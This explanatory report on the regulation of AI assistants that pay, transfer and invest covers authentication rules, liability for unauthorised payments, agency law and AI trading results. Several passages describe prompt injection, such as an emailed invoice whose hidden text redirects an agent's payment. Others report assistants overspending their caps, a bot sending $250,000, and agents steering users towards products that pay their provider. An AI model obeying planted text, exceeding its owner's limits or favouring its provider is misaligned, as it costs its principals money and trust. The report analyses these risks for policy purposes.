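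India's instant payment system, UPI, makes a similar distinction for one-off payments. In September 2025 its operator raised the limit for payments to verified merchants in capital markets and insurance to ₹500,000 per transaction, but kept the ordinary limit for payments between individuals at ₹100,000. The next month it ended "collect" requests between individuals, in which one person asks another for money and the payer approves. Fraudsters had been using these requests to trick people into paying. Merchants could still send them. According to Mills, UPI is now integrating with AI assistants at scale, so these existing rules will increasingly apply to payments that software prepares.

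Since April 2020, Great Britain has also barred gambling businesses from accepting credit cards for most kinds of betting. The Gambling Commission had found that 22% of people who gambled online with a credit card were problem gamblers. It extended the ban to credit card money that passes through an electronic wallet, since gamblers could otherwise top up the wallet first. A ban on an assistant's transfers would similarly need to cover gift cards and prepaid balances.

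### When Europe requires the customer to authenticate

European payment law affects assistants even when their providers are licensed, because it often requires the customer to take part in the payment. Under the EU's 2015 directive, a bank must generally apply strong customer authentication when someone starts an electronic payment. The customer proves her identity with two of three things: something she knows (such as a password), something she has (such as a phone) and something she is (such as a fingerprint). For an online payment, the authentication must also be tied to the exact amount and payee. Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU.

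An assistant can't supply its owner's fingerprint, and an owner who gives it her password and phone codes has defeated the purpose of the check. The technical standards, however, let banks skip the check in certain cases, several of which would suit an assistant:

- **Small online payments:** up to €30 each, until they total €100 or there have been five in a row, depending on which limit the bank applies.
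- **Fixed recurring payments:** the same amount to the same payee, after the customer has authenticated the first one.
- **Trusted payees:** anyone on a list that the customer has confirmed with her bank, which is in effect an allowlist.
- **Transfers to oneself:** between two accounts that the same person holds at the same bank.

Another arrangement covers charges that the seller initiates, such as a monthly bill that varies with usage. The customer authenticates when she agrees to the arrangement, and the seller then collects payments without her involvement.

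If the shop were in Europe, it could therefore fit most of its budgets into the existing rules. One of the owners would authenticate when the assistant signs up for the photo-editing tool, and again when she saves a card with the advertising platform. Later charges could go through without her. She would usually have to authenticate a one-off €400 purchase from a new seller, even if it was well within her budget. The exemptions are optional, so a bank can always require authentication.

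The standards also let payment companies skip authentication for a payment that looks low-risk, if their overall fraud rates are low enough.

| Largest payment exempted | Maximum fraud rate for online card payments | Maximum fraud rate for bank transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A company that wants to exempt card payments of up to €250 must keep fraud below €6 in every €10,000, or below €1 for transfers of the same size. The standards are stricter for transfers but don't ban them, and they give a company more freedom as its fraud rate falls. They measure only fraud, so an assistant that bought the wrong tool with valid authority probably wouldn't affect the figures.

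Mills notes that the EU is addressing authority for agents partly through new payments legislation, a regulation on payment services and a third payments directive that the European Commission proposed in June 2023. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on November 27, 2025. The regulation will apply only after a transition period of well over a year, so in December 2026 the 2015 directive and its authentication standards still govern an assistant's payments.

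### Money transmission and investment advice in the United States

American providers face separate federal and state rules for different activities. The main concept for transfers is money transmission, which federal regulations define as accepting money or something of similar value from one person and sending it to another person or place. A money transmitter must register with the US Treasury's financial crime agency and get a licence in nearly every state where it has customers.

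The federal definition of a money transmitter excludes a company that accepts and sends money only as an integral part of selling goods or providing a service other than money transmission. This exclusion may cover a provider that collects $30 for a photo-editing tool and passes it to the seller, but it wouldn't cover one that sends $30 to the owners' friend, because sending the money would then be the whole service. Federal law therefore distinguishes between a purchase and a transfer here, though state definitions and exemptions vary.

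A software company can avoid many of these licensing requirements by having a bank hold and move the money. Meow, which can let an assistant make transfers, uses a partner bank this way. Licensing therefore determines which company must take responsibility for a transfer, but doesn't necessarily prevent an assistant from making one.

For investments, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 generally applies to anyone whose business is giving paid advice about securities. This could include a provider that charges a monthly fee for an assistant that recommends shares. The Act excludes publishers of general investment commentary, and in 1985 the Supreme Court applied that exclusion to newsletters that gave everyone the same advice. The exclusion is much less likely to cover an assistant with access to details of its user's savings, debts and plans. A company that carries out trades for customers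 may also have to register as a broker.

Brokers have long had rules on standing authority. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that regulates American brokers, generally forbids them to use their own discretion in a customer's account unless the customer has authorized a named individual in writing and the firm has accepted the arrangement in writing. A narrow exception covers price and timing. If a customer orders 100 shares of a particular company, the broker may choose the price and the time of purchase that day without written authorization.

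This distinction is more useful than a ban on everything called investment. By analogy, the owners could tell their assistant to buy 100 shares of a named fund today and let it choose the time, but not the fund. But the requirement to name an individual shows that the rule was written for human decision-makers. A firm that wanted software to exercise the discretion would have to decide which person was answerable for it.

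In its annual oversight report for 2026, published in December 2025, FINRA warned brokerage firms that AI agents may act without human approval, that they may exceed their user's actual or intended authority, and that their chains of decisions can be hard to trace. It didn't prohibit agents from trading, but suggested that firms consider limiting what agents can do, recording their actions and deciding where a person needs to be involved.

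### Should regulators ban whole categories?

A regulator could settle much of the uncertainty by forbidding AI assistants to make transfers or investments for consumers. Providers would know which payments to leave out, and banks could enforce at least part of the rule before money moved. The rule would protect people who never look at their settings as much as those who do. It would also remove the payments most attractive to thieves, without requiring anyone to prove that a particular assistant resists prompt injection.

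Another reason for restrictions is the combined effect of many agents, which no individual owner would think of. Mills warns that if enough people delegated their finances, agents might move money continuously in search of better deals. One person benefits from moving her savings to get a higher rate, but if millions of assistants did so at once, they could change how banks price savings accounts or whether they offer them. Caps that suit each customer don't address this effect.

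But a broad ban on transfers would also stop some of the most useful and least dangerous payments. Mills reports that British savers have £300 billion in low-interest accounts. A ban that ignored the payee would prevent an assistant from moving a saver's money to a higher-interest account in the saver's own name. The ban might also push people towards unlicensed tools, or lead them to share their banking passwords with an assistant, which would be worse than a limited authority that the bank could see.

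Britain instead specifies results and lets firms decide how to achieve them. The FCA says its approach to AI is based on principles and outcomes, and that it doesn't plan extra regulations for the technology. Under the Consumer Duty, for example, a bank would have to show that its customers understand what they have delegated and don't suffer foreseeable harm. It could meet that standard with spending caps, approval requests, lists of trusted payees or a new method.

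Fixed limits go out of date. India raised its standard limit more than sevenfold in three years. In Britain, the FCA stopped setting a £100 limit on contactless card payments in March 2026 and let firms with good fraud controls choose their own. AI has changed faster than either payment system, so a list of forbidden tasks from 2024 would probably be outdated by now.

Industry mostly supports the flexible approach. According to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026), firms have asked for outcome-based rules tied to different levels of autonomy. UK Finance (2025), which represents British banks and payment firms, cautioned against premature guidance on agents, though it also complained that existing principles left liability and human oversight unclear. Banks have an obvious interest in flexible rules, but a detailed rule written before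 anyone knew how people would use these assistants could easily have restricted the wrong thing.

Flexible rules are less attractive to a small provider that wants to know whether its product is legal. The British government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* calls for a single authoritative source of guidance from all the regulators, and notes that smaller firms and newcomers find it harder to use the existing schemes for testing products. A three-person company that can't pay lawyers to interpret "foreseeable harm", as a large bank can, may leave out transfers rather than risk being wrong.

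Outcomes also take time to appear. Mills accepts that customers may suffer harm before they know about it, and that one-off consent may not be enough when software makes thousands of small decisions. A regulator can learn from a year of mistaken subscriptions and make firms improve their approval screens, but this does little to help someone whose assistant has already sent her house deposit to a thief.

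The two approaches overlap. The Consumer Duty applies only to companies inside the regulatory perimeter, which is itself defined by a list of activities. The FCA also bans products outright when it thinks they are harmful enough. It banned the sale of binary options, which are all-or-nothing bets on prices, to retail customers in 2019, and banned the sale of cryptocurrency derivatives to them in 2021. The second ban also covered certain exchange-traded cryptocurrency products until October 2025.

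The European fraud thresholds are a promising model for assistants because they set a fixed limit and let firms earn a higher one. A regulator could let providers offer small transfers without approval to payees the customer has already confirmed, require approval for all other transfers, and raise the limit for firms whose customers lose little. The regulator would have to count losses beyond fraud, since an assistant can also lose money by exceeding its authority or misunderstanding a request. Firms would need to report those losses in a common format, along with the number and value of payments their assistants made.

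## Who bears the loss when an assistant oversteps?

Suppose the shop's assistant spends its whole $1,500 advertising budget for the month, then buys another $600 of advertising space from a small website. The advertisements run as ordered, but the owners didn't want them. The owners could ask for their money back from the website, their bank or card issuer, or the company that provides the assistant.

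If the law treats the payment as unauthorised, the bank or card issuer usually has to refund most of it. Otherwise the owners need another ground for complaint, such as that the advertisements they paid for never appeared. The available grounds depend on the payment method.

### What each route offers

These are the main rights of consumers in the United States and Britain.

| Route and complaint | Deadline | What the customer can recover |
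|---|---|---|
| US credit card, unauthorised use | None fixed | All but $50 |
| US credit card, purchase not delivered as agreed | 60 days from the statement | The disputed charge |
| US bank account or debit card, unauthorised payment | Two business days or 60 days, depending on the case | All but $50 or $500; possibly less after 60 days |
| Visa or Mastercard dispute under the network's rules | Usually 120 days | The charge, unless the seller successfully contests it |
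| British bank account or debit card, unauthorised payment | 13 months | Everything, or all but £35 in some cases |
| British direct debit, collected in error | None | Everything |
| British direct debit, much larger than the customer could have expected | Eight weeks | Everything |
| British bank transfer, customer tricked into sending it | 13 months | Up to £85,000, less an excess of up to £100 |
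| Stablecoin payment | Not applicable | Nothing as of right |

In a card dispute, the issuer takes the money back from the seller's bank, and the seller normally pays. Goodwin explains that American law lets a consumer dispute a credit card purchase that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, but gives her no equivalent right for a debit card. The card networks fill much of this gap voluntarily. According to the Consumer Bankers Association's white paper *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), the major networks waive cardholders' liability for unauthorised payments and let them dispute other charges.

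Direct debits are easy to reverse in Britain, where a bank must refund a payment immediately if the seller collects the wrong amount. The seller can still pursue the customer for anything she owes under the contract.

A stablecoin payment over x402 settles at once, and nobody has a right to reverse it, according to FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*. Many stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, but they generally wait for a request from a court or the police.

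The Consumer Bankers Association worries that assistants looking for lower prices will steer payments towards such routes, because sellers who use them avoid card fees. An assistant told to find the cheapest photo-editing tool might save the owners a dollar but give up their right to dispute the charge. The share of a loss that the owners recover, r in the earlier formula, therefore depends on the route as well as the type of payment.

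### Access without permission

The extra $600 of advertising raises the legal question of whether a payment is unauthorised when the principal gave the assistant access to the money but not permission for that payment. Nobody has properly tested this question on software.

In the United States, a federal rule called Regulation E covers electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that somebody else initiates without "actual authority" and that brings the consumer no benefit (quoted in Bankers Compliance's *Electronic Fund Transfers*).

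The consumer's maximum loss then depends on how quickly she notifies the bank, under *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* in eCFR, the online federal code. Suppose a thief steals her debit card and takes $300 in the first two business days after she notices the theft, then $700 over the following week. If she tells the bank within those two days, she loses at most $50. If she waits until the end of that week, she can lose $500, provided the bank shows that an earlier report would have prevented the later thefts.

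These limits don't apply when the consumer gave the person her card or login. The official commentary on Regulation E gives the example of a relative or co-worker who exceeds their authority. If one of the shop's owners lent her brother her personal debit card to buy groceries and he bought a $600 television, she would bear the whole loss. She would remain liable for his payments until she told the bank that he was no longer authorized.

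An AI assistant may not be a "person" to whom someone can give a card. *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, defines a person as a human being or an organisation. If a company runs the assistant, a bank could argue that the owner gave her card details to that company. If she runs the assistant on her own laptop, the bank could argue that she made the payment herself, using a tool. She loses the $600 if either argument succeeds.

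An attack could produce a different answer, depending on how it worked. If planted text makes the assistant reveal her card number and a thief uses it, the thief initiated the payment and she never gave him the card, so the limits on her liability should apply. If the text instead makes the assistant send the thief $600, the payment came from software she had deliberately given access, so her legal position may be much worse even though the loss is the same.

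The Consumer Bankers Association points out that the bank must prove a payment was authorised. But if giving an assistant access to an account is enough to authorise its payments, the bank may only have to show that the owner connected the assistant. An owner who wants to cut off an assistant should therefore tell her bank as well as the assistant's provider.

### Actual and apparent authority

Agency law, the law on people who act for others, has long dealt with agents who exceed their instructions. An agent has actual authority if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants him to act. He has apparent authority if something the principal did leads an outsider to reasonably believe he has permission, even if he doesn't. The principal is bound in either case. Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook* (2025) also lists implied authority, which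 generally covers the steps an agent needs to take to do what the principal asked.

The shop's assistant had no actual authority to spend the extra $600, because the owners had told it to stop at $1,500. The seller of the advertising didn't know about the limit. It received an ordinary order with a valid card, so the assistant may have had apparent authority.

This matters most for credit cards, which come under a separate federal rule, Regulation Z. A payment is unauthorised under that rule only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company let a pilot use its fuel card for certain flights, and he charged about $89,000 of fuel for other flights. A federal appeals court held the company responsible because giving him the card had made him look authorised to the fuel sellers.

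The comparison with the shop is close, but the pilot was human. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American agency law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, not as agents. That would probably be worse for the owners, because they couldn't argue that a tool had exceeded its authority.

Courts have ruled on disputes over simpler software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault had led trading programs on a cryptocurrency exchange to swap coins at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, but Singapore's Court of Appeal held that it had no right to do so. To decide whether anyone had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. That approach works for a program that always does the same thing with the same inputs, but is less helpful for an AI model, whose developers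 may not foresee that it will buy advertising from a particular website.

Apparent authority also gives the owners a reason to make their limits visible to sellers, because a private instruction to stop at $1,500 can't affect what a seller believes. A seller that has to check a signed mandate, such as AP2's, can't reasonably believe the assistant may exceed the limits stated there.

### How settled is the American position?

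Opinions differ on who bears the loss. Goodwin considers disputes between users and banks largely settled, and says users are responsible for whatever follows when they hand over their credentials. The Consumer Bankers Association says it is "at best, unclear" whether permission to use an AI agent gives the agent authority under the credit card rule. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, says Regulation E provides no clear framework for these disputes.

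FBT Gibbons describes an agent told to buy a replacement filter that buys the wrong one at twice the price. The buyer authorised the agent's access but not this purchase, and the rule has only two categories, authorised and unauthorised payments. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks could instead end up unwittingly covering the cost of agents' mistakes.

Goodwin's reading seems strongest for an ordinary mistaken payment from a consumer's bank account, because the commentary on Regulation E applies almost exactly the same rule to people. It is less certain for credit cards, and least certain when an attacker has taken control of the assistant.

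Some banks have changed their terms to make customers responsible for AI agents before the courts have settled the question. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reports a change to that bank's terms in November, and Inteligencia's blog post *AI Agent Liability* (2026) describes similar terms at Citi, PNC and Citizens. Federal law doesn't let a bank take away a consumer's rights under Regulation E by contract, so the new terms may be unenforceable except where the consumer was already liable, and there they may add little. But they may still discourage customers who read them from complaining. California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

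### Consent in Britain and the European Union

Under British and EU law, who bears the loss depends on whether the payer consented to the payment. She can consent in advance to a series of payments, in the form she has agreed with her bank. If she didn't consent, a British bank must generally refund her by the end of the next business day. EU rules are nearly the same, except that the most she can lose when someone misuses her lost or stolen card is €50 instead of £35.

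Neither has an express rule, like the one in Regulation E, for a person who was given access and went too far. A British customer therefore has more room to argue that a £600 payment above her cap was unauthorised. But her bank can also argue that she deliberately or very carelessly failed to protect her login details, in which case she can lose the whole amount. She would be in a much better position if the assistant had a restricted token from the bank than if she had typed her password into a chat.

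The UK Supreme Court has also treated payments ordered by an agent differently from those ordered by the customer. In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), fraudsters had persuaded a woman to send £700,000 abroad. The court held that the bank had no duty to refuse because she had given clear instructions herself. But when an agent gives the instructions, a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect the agent of defrauding the customer must check before it pays. The court was considering human agents, such as company directors. An assistant controlled by an attacker behaves much like a dishonest director, but no court has decided whether the same duty applies to payments the assistant orders.

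### When the AI is the one deceived

Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse many customers who were tricked into sending a transfer. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. The scheme covers consumers, charities and very small businesses. It doesn't cover card payments, payments abroad or ordinary disputes with a genuine seller. A customer who was grossly negligent may get nothing. The EU has no equivalent scheme in force.

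The scheme may not help if the fraudster tricks only the customer's software. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, describes a hypothetical small business whose agent settles routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to use new bank details. The agent pays the fraudster, although the owner has not clicked on a bad link or approved the payment.

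The bank can argue that the payment was authorised, because the owner let the agent settle invoices. If she then claims under the scam scheme, the bank can reply that the scheme covers fraud that manipulates, deceives or persuades "a consumer", and nobody deceived her. RUSI concludes that the payment may be too authorised for the protection against unauthorised payments and not "sufficiently human-led" for the scam scheme.

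This gap may be narrower for businesses than it looks. A company can be deceived only through someone who works for it, so a bank could hardly refuse to reimburse a company because the fraudster fooled its bookkeeper rather than its owner. It would be a small step to treat software that does the bookkeeper's job the same way, but a private individual has no such comparison to rely on.

RUSI also distinguishes permission to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details from a wider discretion to choose recipients. The narrower permission could protect the shop's owners. If they authorise payments only to listed account numbers, a payment to a fraudster's account is plainly outside their consent, and they can claim under the ordinary rules on unauthorised payments. A general instruction to "pay our invoices" may cover the fraudulent payment too.

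Lawyers at Pinsent Masons expect Britain to extend its scheme for scam losses. The firm's *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* gives hidden instructions and deceptive product listings as examples of tricks the extended scheme might cover. Regulators would have to decide which losses count, and whether a developer should pay if the fraudster exploited a weakness in its software.

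### Judging authorisation in two steps

Pinsent Masons also suggests how regulators might decide whether a payment was authorised. Someone who gives an agent a budget of £100 a month hasn't specifically approved any one purchase. A bank or court could first ask whether she authorised the agent to act for her, and within what limits, and then whether the payment was within those limits. If it wasn't, the company that deployed the agent might have to take some responsibility.

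Applied to a London version of the shop, the test might work like this:

| Payment | Did the owners authorise this kind of activity? | Was the payment within their limits? | Who might pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| £300 of advertising that brings in no sales | Yes | Yes | The owners |
| £600 of advertising above the monthly cap | Yes | No | The assistant's provider, at least in part |
| £600 transfer, made with a password the assistant found in an email | No | No | The owners' bank, unless they were grossly negligent |
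| A £30 tool that can't open the owners' files | Yes | Probably | Unclear |

The test separates the £600 of advertising from the £600 transfer, whereas a rule based only on access might treat both as authorised. It also gives owners a reason to write precise limits. It helps much less with the £30 tool. Goodwin describes a similar case in which an agent books a connecting flight that meets all the user's stated conditions but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveller could say that a usable ticket was an unstated condition. Nobody can list every such condition in advance, so the second step would still lead to disputes.

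### What the bank can see

Assigning the loss also requires knowing what the shopper authorised, which a bank may not see even when it can see what a shopping agent spent. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) covers a November discussion of how banks could check that authorisation, held at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a bank-owned company that runs American payment systems. The panel also heard that a shopping task might give software access to more of a bank account than the purchase needs, which makes an overspend easier to commit and harder for the bank to recognise.

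In the shop's case, the bank would see a $600 payment to a website that sells advertising. The $1,500 cap might exist only in the owners' conversation with their assistant. If the owners had set the cap with their card issuer instead, the issuer would probably have declined the payment, and there would be nothing to dispute.

Visa's new rules are meant to preserve some of the missing evidence. Visa released its framework for payments by AI agents on April 18, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Goodwin says a company that lets users buy through agents must register with Visa, verify the user's instructions, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records. FBT Gibbons adds that the payment must use a token issued for the purpose, and that Mastercard's public rules don't yet mention agents.

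Visa's *Security and Trust* says that purchases by agents carry their own identifiers so that a bank can apply different risk checks to them. An identifier shows that software made the purchase but doesn't by itself show whether the owner wanted it.

Visa's framework gives the cardholder less protection from losses. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* quotes a rule that makes the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". Under that rule, a misunderstanding by the assistant would be a poor reason for a dispute, though the cardholder could presumably still dispute a charge if the seller delivered nothing. Visa's rules also can't remove the cardholder's rights under Regulation Z.

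According to TinyFish, order confirmations must be kept for 120 days, and neither Visa nor Mastercard has a public dispute code for purchases by agents. The confirmations show what the assistant bought, but not why it thought the owners wanted it. They may also be deleted before a dispute begins, since a British customer has up to 13 months to report an unauthorised debit card payment. The shop's owners should keep their own copy of the limits they set.

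### Should the assistant's provider pay?

A New York enforcement attorney on the Clearing House panel thought that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. A good argument for this is that the provider designs the controls, can improve them, and can spread the cost of rare mistakes over all its customers. An owner can do little about a model that exceeds a spending cap.

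A user whose assistant oversteps would currently struggle to make the provider pay. According to Goodwin, American payment law doesn't settle disputes between users and providers, so courts would look at what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. The Consumer Bankers Association reports that participants at its 2025 symposium doubted whether many consumers could bring small claims. Most online services write their own terms and use arbitration clauses to prevent customers from suing as a group, and few people would hire a lawyer over $600.

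Automatic liability would create problems too, because a customer who merely regrets a purchase could blame the assistant, and the provider might then withhold more types of payment from everyone. Suresh warns sellers about such false claims in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*. She works for Worldpay, a payment processor whose customers are sellers, but users do have an incentive to describe regret as a software error.

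Some companies have volunteered to take on part of the risk. In April 2026, American Express committed to backing its cardholders' purchases through registered agents. Suresh notes that this protects the cardholder but doesn't settle which losses the seller has to absorb. For other cards, she finds that it is fairly clear who bears the loss from outright fraud, but that nobody has a clear answer for misunderstood instructions.

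### The same $600 on four routes

The shop has business accounts, which get less protection than personal ones in the United States. Regulation E covers only accounts opened mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Business transfers come under state law, which lets a bank and its customer agree on a reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss, even if the payment was unauthorised. An assistant that has the owners' login will pass most of these procedures.

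A business also has much less time to return an unauthorised direct debit. Under American network rules, a consumer's bank has 60 days to send one back, but a business's bank usually has only two banking days. The owners would have to check their account every day.

Credit cards protect small firms better. The $50 limit on liability for unauthorised use also applies to business credit cards, but a company with ten or more employee cards from one issuer can agree to waive it. The federal right to dispute billing errors, including undelivered purchases, covers only consumers' cards, so the shop would have to rely on the card network's rules.

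The next table compares the shop's $600 overspend with a $600 fraud in which a fake website takes the money and runs no advertisements.

| Route | Real website, advertisements ran | Fake website, no advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Business credit card | The owners probably pay | Good chance of a refund through a card dispute |
| Direct debit | The owners probably pay | Poor chance, unless they report it almost immediately and can show it was unauthorised |
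| Bank transfer | The owners probably pay | The bank can ask for the money back, but the fraudster has to still have it |
| Stablecoin | The owners pay | Almost none, unless the issuer freezes the tokens |

The first column hardly varies because the website delivered what the assistant ordered, which leaves the owners little ground for a dispute on any route. Their best hope is a goodwill refund from the website or the assistant's provider. A card protects them far better against a dishonest seller than against their own assistant's mistakes. A cap that stops a mistaken payment helps them much more than a right to complain about it afterward.

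The entries in the second column vary widely, which supports letting the assistant pay unfamiliar sellers by credit card and reserving other payment methods for payees the owners already know. On this evidence, buying a $30 subscription from an unknown seller with stablecoins is less prudent than buying it by card, even though the owners' rules allow subscriptions.

A London shop would be better protected paying by bank transfer. If the fake website had tricked one of the owners into sending £600, the bank would normally have to refund at least £500. But if only the assistant had been tricked, the refund would depend on whether deceiving software counts as deceiving the customer.

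## Can transfers and investments be delegated safely?

Many people lose money by leaving it where it is, and an assistant that can't make transfers or investments can do little about it. Low-interest British accounts hold £300 billion, and Mills reports that 61% of people with at least £10,000 to invest keep three-quarters or more of it in cash. Only 9% of adults take financial advice in a given year.

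If savers earned one more percentage point on the £300 billion, they would gain £3 billion a year. The real gain would probably be smaller, because banks might cut their best rates if everybody moved their money. Moving £10,000 from an account that pays 1% to one that pays 4% would earn a saver an extra £300 a year. She would save far less by letting an assistant find her a cheaper photo-editing tool.

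If an assistant only recommends the better account and leaves her to move the money, someone who has ignored her savings for years may well ignore the recommendation too. Mills argues that the most powerful benefit of AI agents is good results for people who lack the time, skill or confidence to manage their money. The British consumer group Which? (2026) told the FCA that agents might track interest rates, switch accounts at the best moment and help people avoid decisions based on fear or impulse.

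### The case for withholding them

Mistakes with transfers can be very large. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reports that an AI trading bot sent $250,000 instead of a small tip. A $100 cap would have stopped that payment, so the incident supports caps more than a ban.

Investment fraud is harder to prevent with a cap, because people invest large sums on purpose. According to Which?, British consumers lost £144.4 million to investment scams in 2024 and were reimbursed in only 50% of cases, compared with 88% for transfer scams overall. Those victims made the investments themselves, but Which? worries that an assistant could buy a fraudulent product on its own. It also wants to keep some "positive friction", or pauses in which a customer can reconsider, which standing authority removes.

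Even an honest assistant's investment decisions are very hard to check. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Jackson Wang (2026) estimated how much of each AI trader's return came from skill rather than from general market movement. After about a year of trading, the estimate typically had a standard error of 7.2 percentage points. With that much noise, an assistant that truly beat the market by three points a year would need about 23 years of results to show it convincingly.

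The assistant might also favour its provider. Which? warns that an agent could promote expensive products to earn more commission, and Mills adds that an interface optimised for sales might still look neutral. Suppose the shop's owners have an assistant invest $10,000, and it picks a fund that charges 1.5% a year over a similar one that charges 0.2%. They would pay an extra $130 a year in fees, even though no payment broke their limits. Favouring the provider can also cancel out the benefit of delegation, since a bank's own assistant has little reason to move a customer's savings to a rival.

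### Six kinds of transfer and investment

These dangers vary enormously within each payment type, so it helps to divide transfers and investments into three kinds each.

| Payment | What the assistant decides | Main danger | Suitable safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the owners' own accounts | When to move money, and how much | Too little left for bills | Confirmed accounts, minimum balance |
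| To named payees | When to pay, and how much up to a cap | A thief changes the bank details | Payee list, caps, delay after any change |
| To strangers | Possibly everything | Theft of the whole amount | Approval of each payment, then a delay |
| Fixed regular investing | Almost nothing | The owners chose a poor fund | Named fund, fixed amount, expiry date |
| Rebalancing under a written policy | How to carry out the required trades | A vague policy, or needless trading | Target percentages, permitted funds, a check by ordinary software |
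| Free trading | What to buy and sell, and when | Poor judgement, fraud or steering | A licensed manager, or a small separate account without borrowing |

For transfers between the owners' accounts, the list of permitted accounts matters more than the cap on amounts. If the shop needs $8,000 a month for bills, the owners could let the assistant move anything above $10,000 into savings. Only a person should be able to add an account to the list, because otherwise an attacker could add his own. Britain's variable recurring payments already support this kind of transfer.

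Payments to named payees need a similar rule about bank details. The owners could let the assistant pay their advertising agency up to $500 a month, but only to the account number they have verified. If someone emails to request payment to a new number, one of the owners should phone the agency. The new number should then stay unusable for a day, though this delay helps only if somebody reads a notice of the change.

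Investing a fixed amount on a regular schedule requires so little judgement that a broker's ordinary scheduling software can do it. An assistant might improve on this by skipping a month when the shop is short of cash.

Rebalancing means restoring a portfolio to chosen proportions. Suppose the owners want 60% of their investments in a share fund and 40% in a bond fund, and their policy is to trade when either is more than five percentage points off. Share prices rise until the owners have $6,800 in shares and $3,200 in bonds. Under the policy, the assistant must then sell $800 of shares and buy bonds, and anyone can check the figure with a spreadsheet.

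People also use "rebalance" more loosely. When Robinhood (2026) announced that customers could connect AI agents to its brokerage, it suggested having one rebalance "toward the strongest opportunities". The agent would have to judge which opportunities are strongest, so this instruction lets it decide what to trade.

Owners who want unrestricted trading could have the assistant collect their instructions and pass the decisions to a licensed investment manager. The manager would have legal duties to them, but would charge a fee and might do worse than a cheap index fund.

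### What British banks have tried

NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were preparing trials of AI agents with retail customers in December 2025, according to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*. Their plans were fairly cautious, and none described letting an assistant pay strangers or trade freely. NatWest was testing AI on complaints. Lloyds had started a pilot among its employees, and suggested that savings might one day go automatically into tax-free accounts if customers agreed beforehand. Starling wanted a tool that would set up budgets and standing orders for customers who asked.

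The launches Mills mentions from the first half of 2026 are also mostly about information and advice. NatWest launched a home-buying advice service in April, and in May OpenAI announced that American users could connect their financial accounts to ChatGPT. An assistant that can read a bank balance may give better advice, but these launches don't show how often it would make mistakes if it could move the money, or how much its users would gain.

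### Brokerages that admit assistants

Since May 2026, the American brokerage Robinhood has let customers connect an outside agent to a separate trading account, where the agent can use only the money they deposit. Customers get a notification of each trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. At launch, agents could trade only shares.

With those restrictions, an owner who deposits $2,000 can lose at most $2,000. But Robinhood plans to add futures, on which an owner can lose more than they put in, so the separate account may not always limit the loss to the deposit.

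In late September, Robinhood began offering built-in trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). Users choose a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and give it instructions in plain English. They can limit how much it trades at a time and require approval for each transaction. An agent can also run a continuous strategy overnight, when its owner is unlikely to be watching.

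Customers had opened over 150,000 agent accounts by then, and Robinhood counted nearly 30 million agent transactions a day. That is about 200 a day per account, so the figure probably includes requests for information as well as trades. eToro, Public and Coinbase let customers connect their own agents too.

Robinhood says in its May terms that it doesn't supervise or audit outside agents and that customers assume all the risk. It also maintains that hosting agents isn't financial advice, though Roberts finds the legal position unclear. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that American lawmakers have questioned the Securities and Exchange Commission about investor protection. The number of accounts shows that people want these agents, but it doesn't show whether they make money.

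### How well AI trades

Wang had six small and mid-size models trade in replays of three periods of the US stock market. The models saw each headline only after it was published, and the results below come from runs that hid company names and dates.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers two fleets of agents that the authors' own company ran. One fleet traded memecoins (cryptocurrencies based on jokes) with users' real money, and the other traded crypto futures, mostly with simulated money.

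AI models have also competed in public trading contests. In Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1, each model traded $10,000 of real money. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* covers the first season, in cryptocurrency, and a Bloomberg article republished by ThinkAdvisor (2026) covers four later contests in US technology shares. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes a currency trading contest.

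| Test | Sample and period | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, rising market | 6 models, January 2 to November 11, 2026 | Model averages from −0.6% to +8.1% | S&P 500 fund: +12.1% |
| Wang, falling market | Same 6 models, 2022 | −8.4% to +1.4% | S&P 500 fund: −18.6% |
| Wang, crash and recovery | Same 6 models, 2020 | +0.9% to +25.4% | S&P 500 fund: +17.2% |
| Barton and colleagues, memecoins | 3,505 funded accounts, 21 days in early 2026 | 16.2% made a profit | None |
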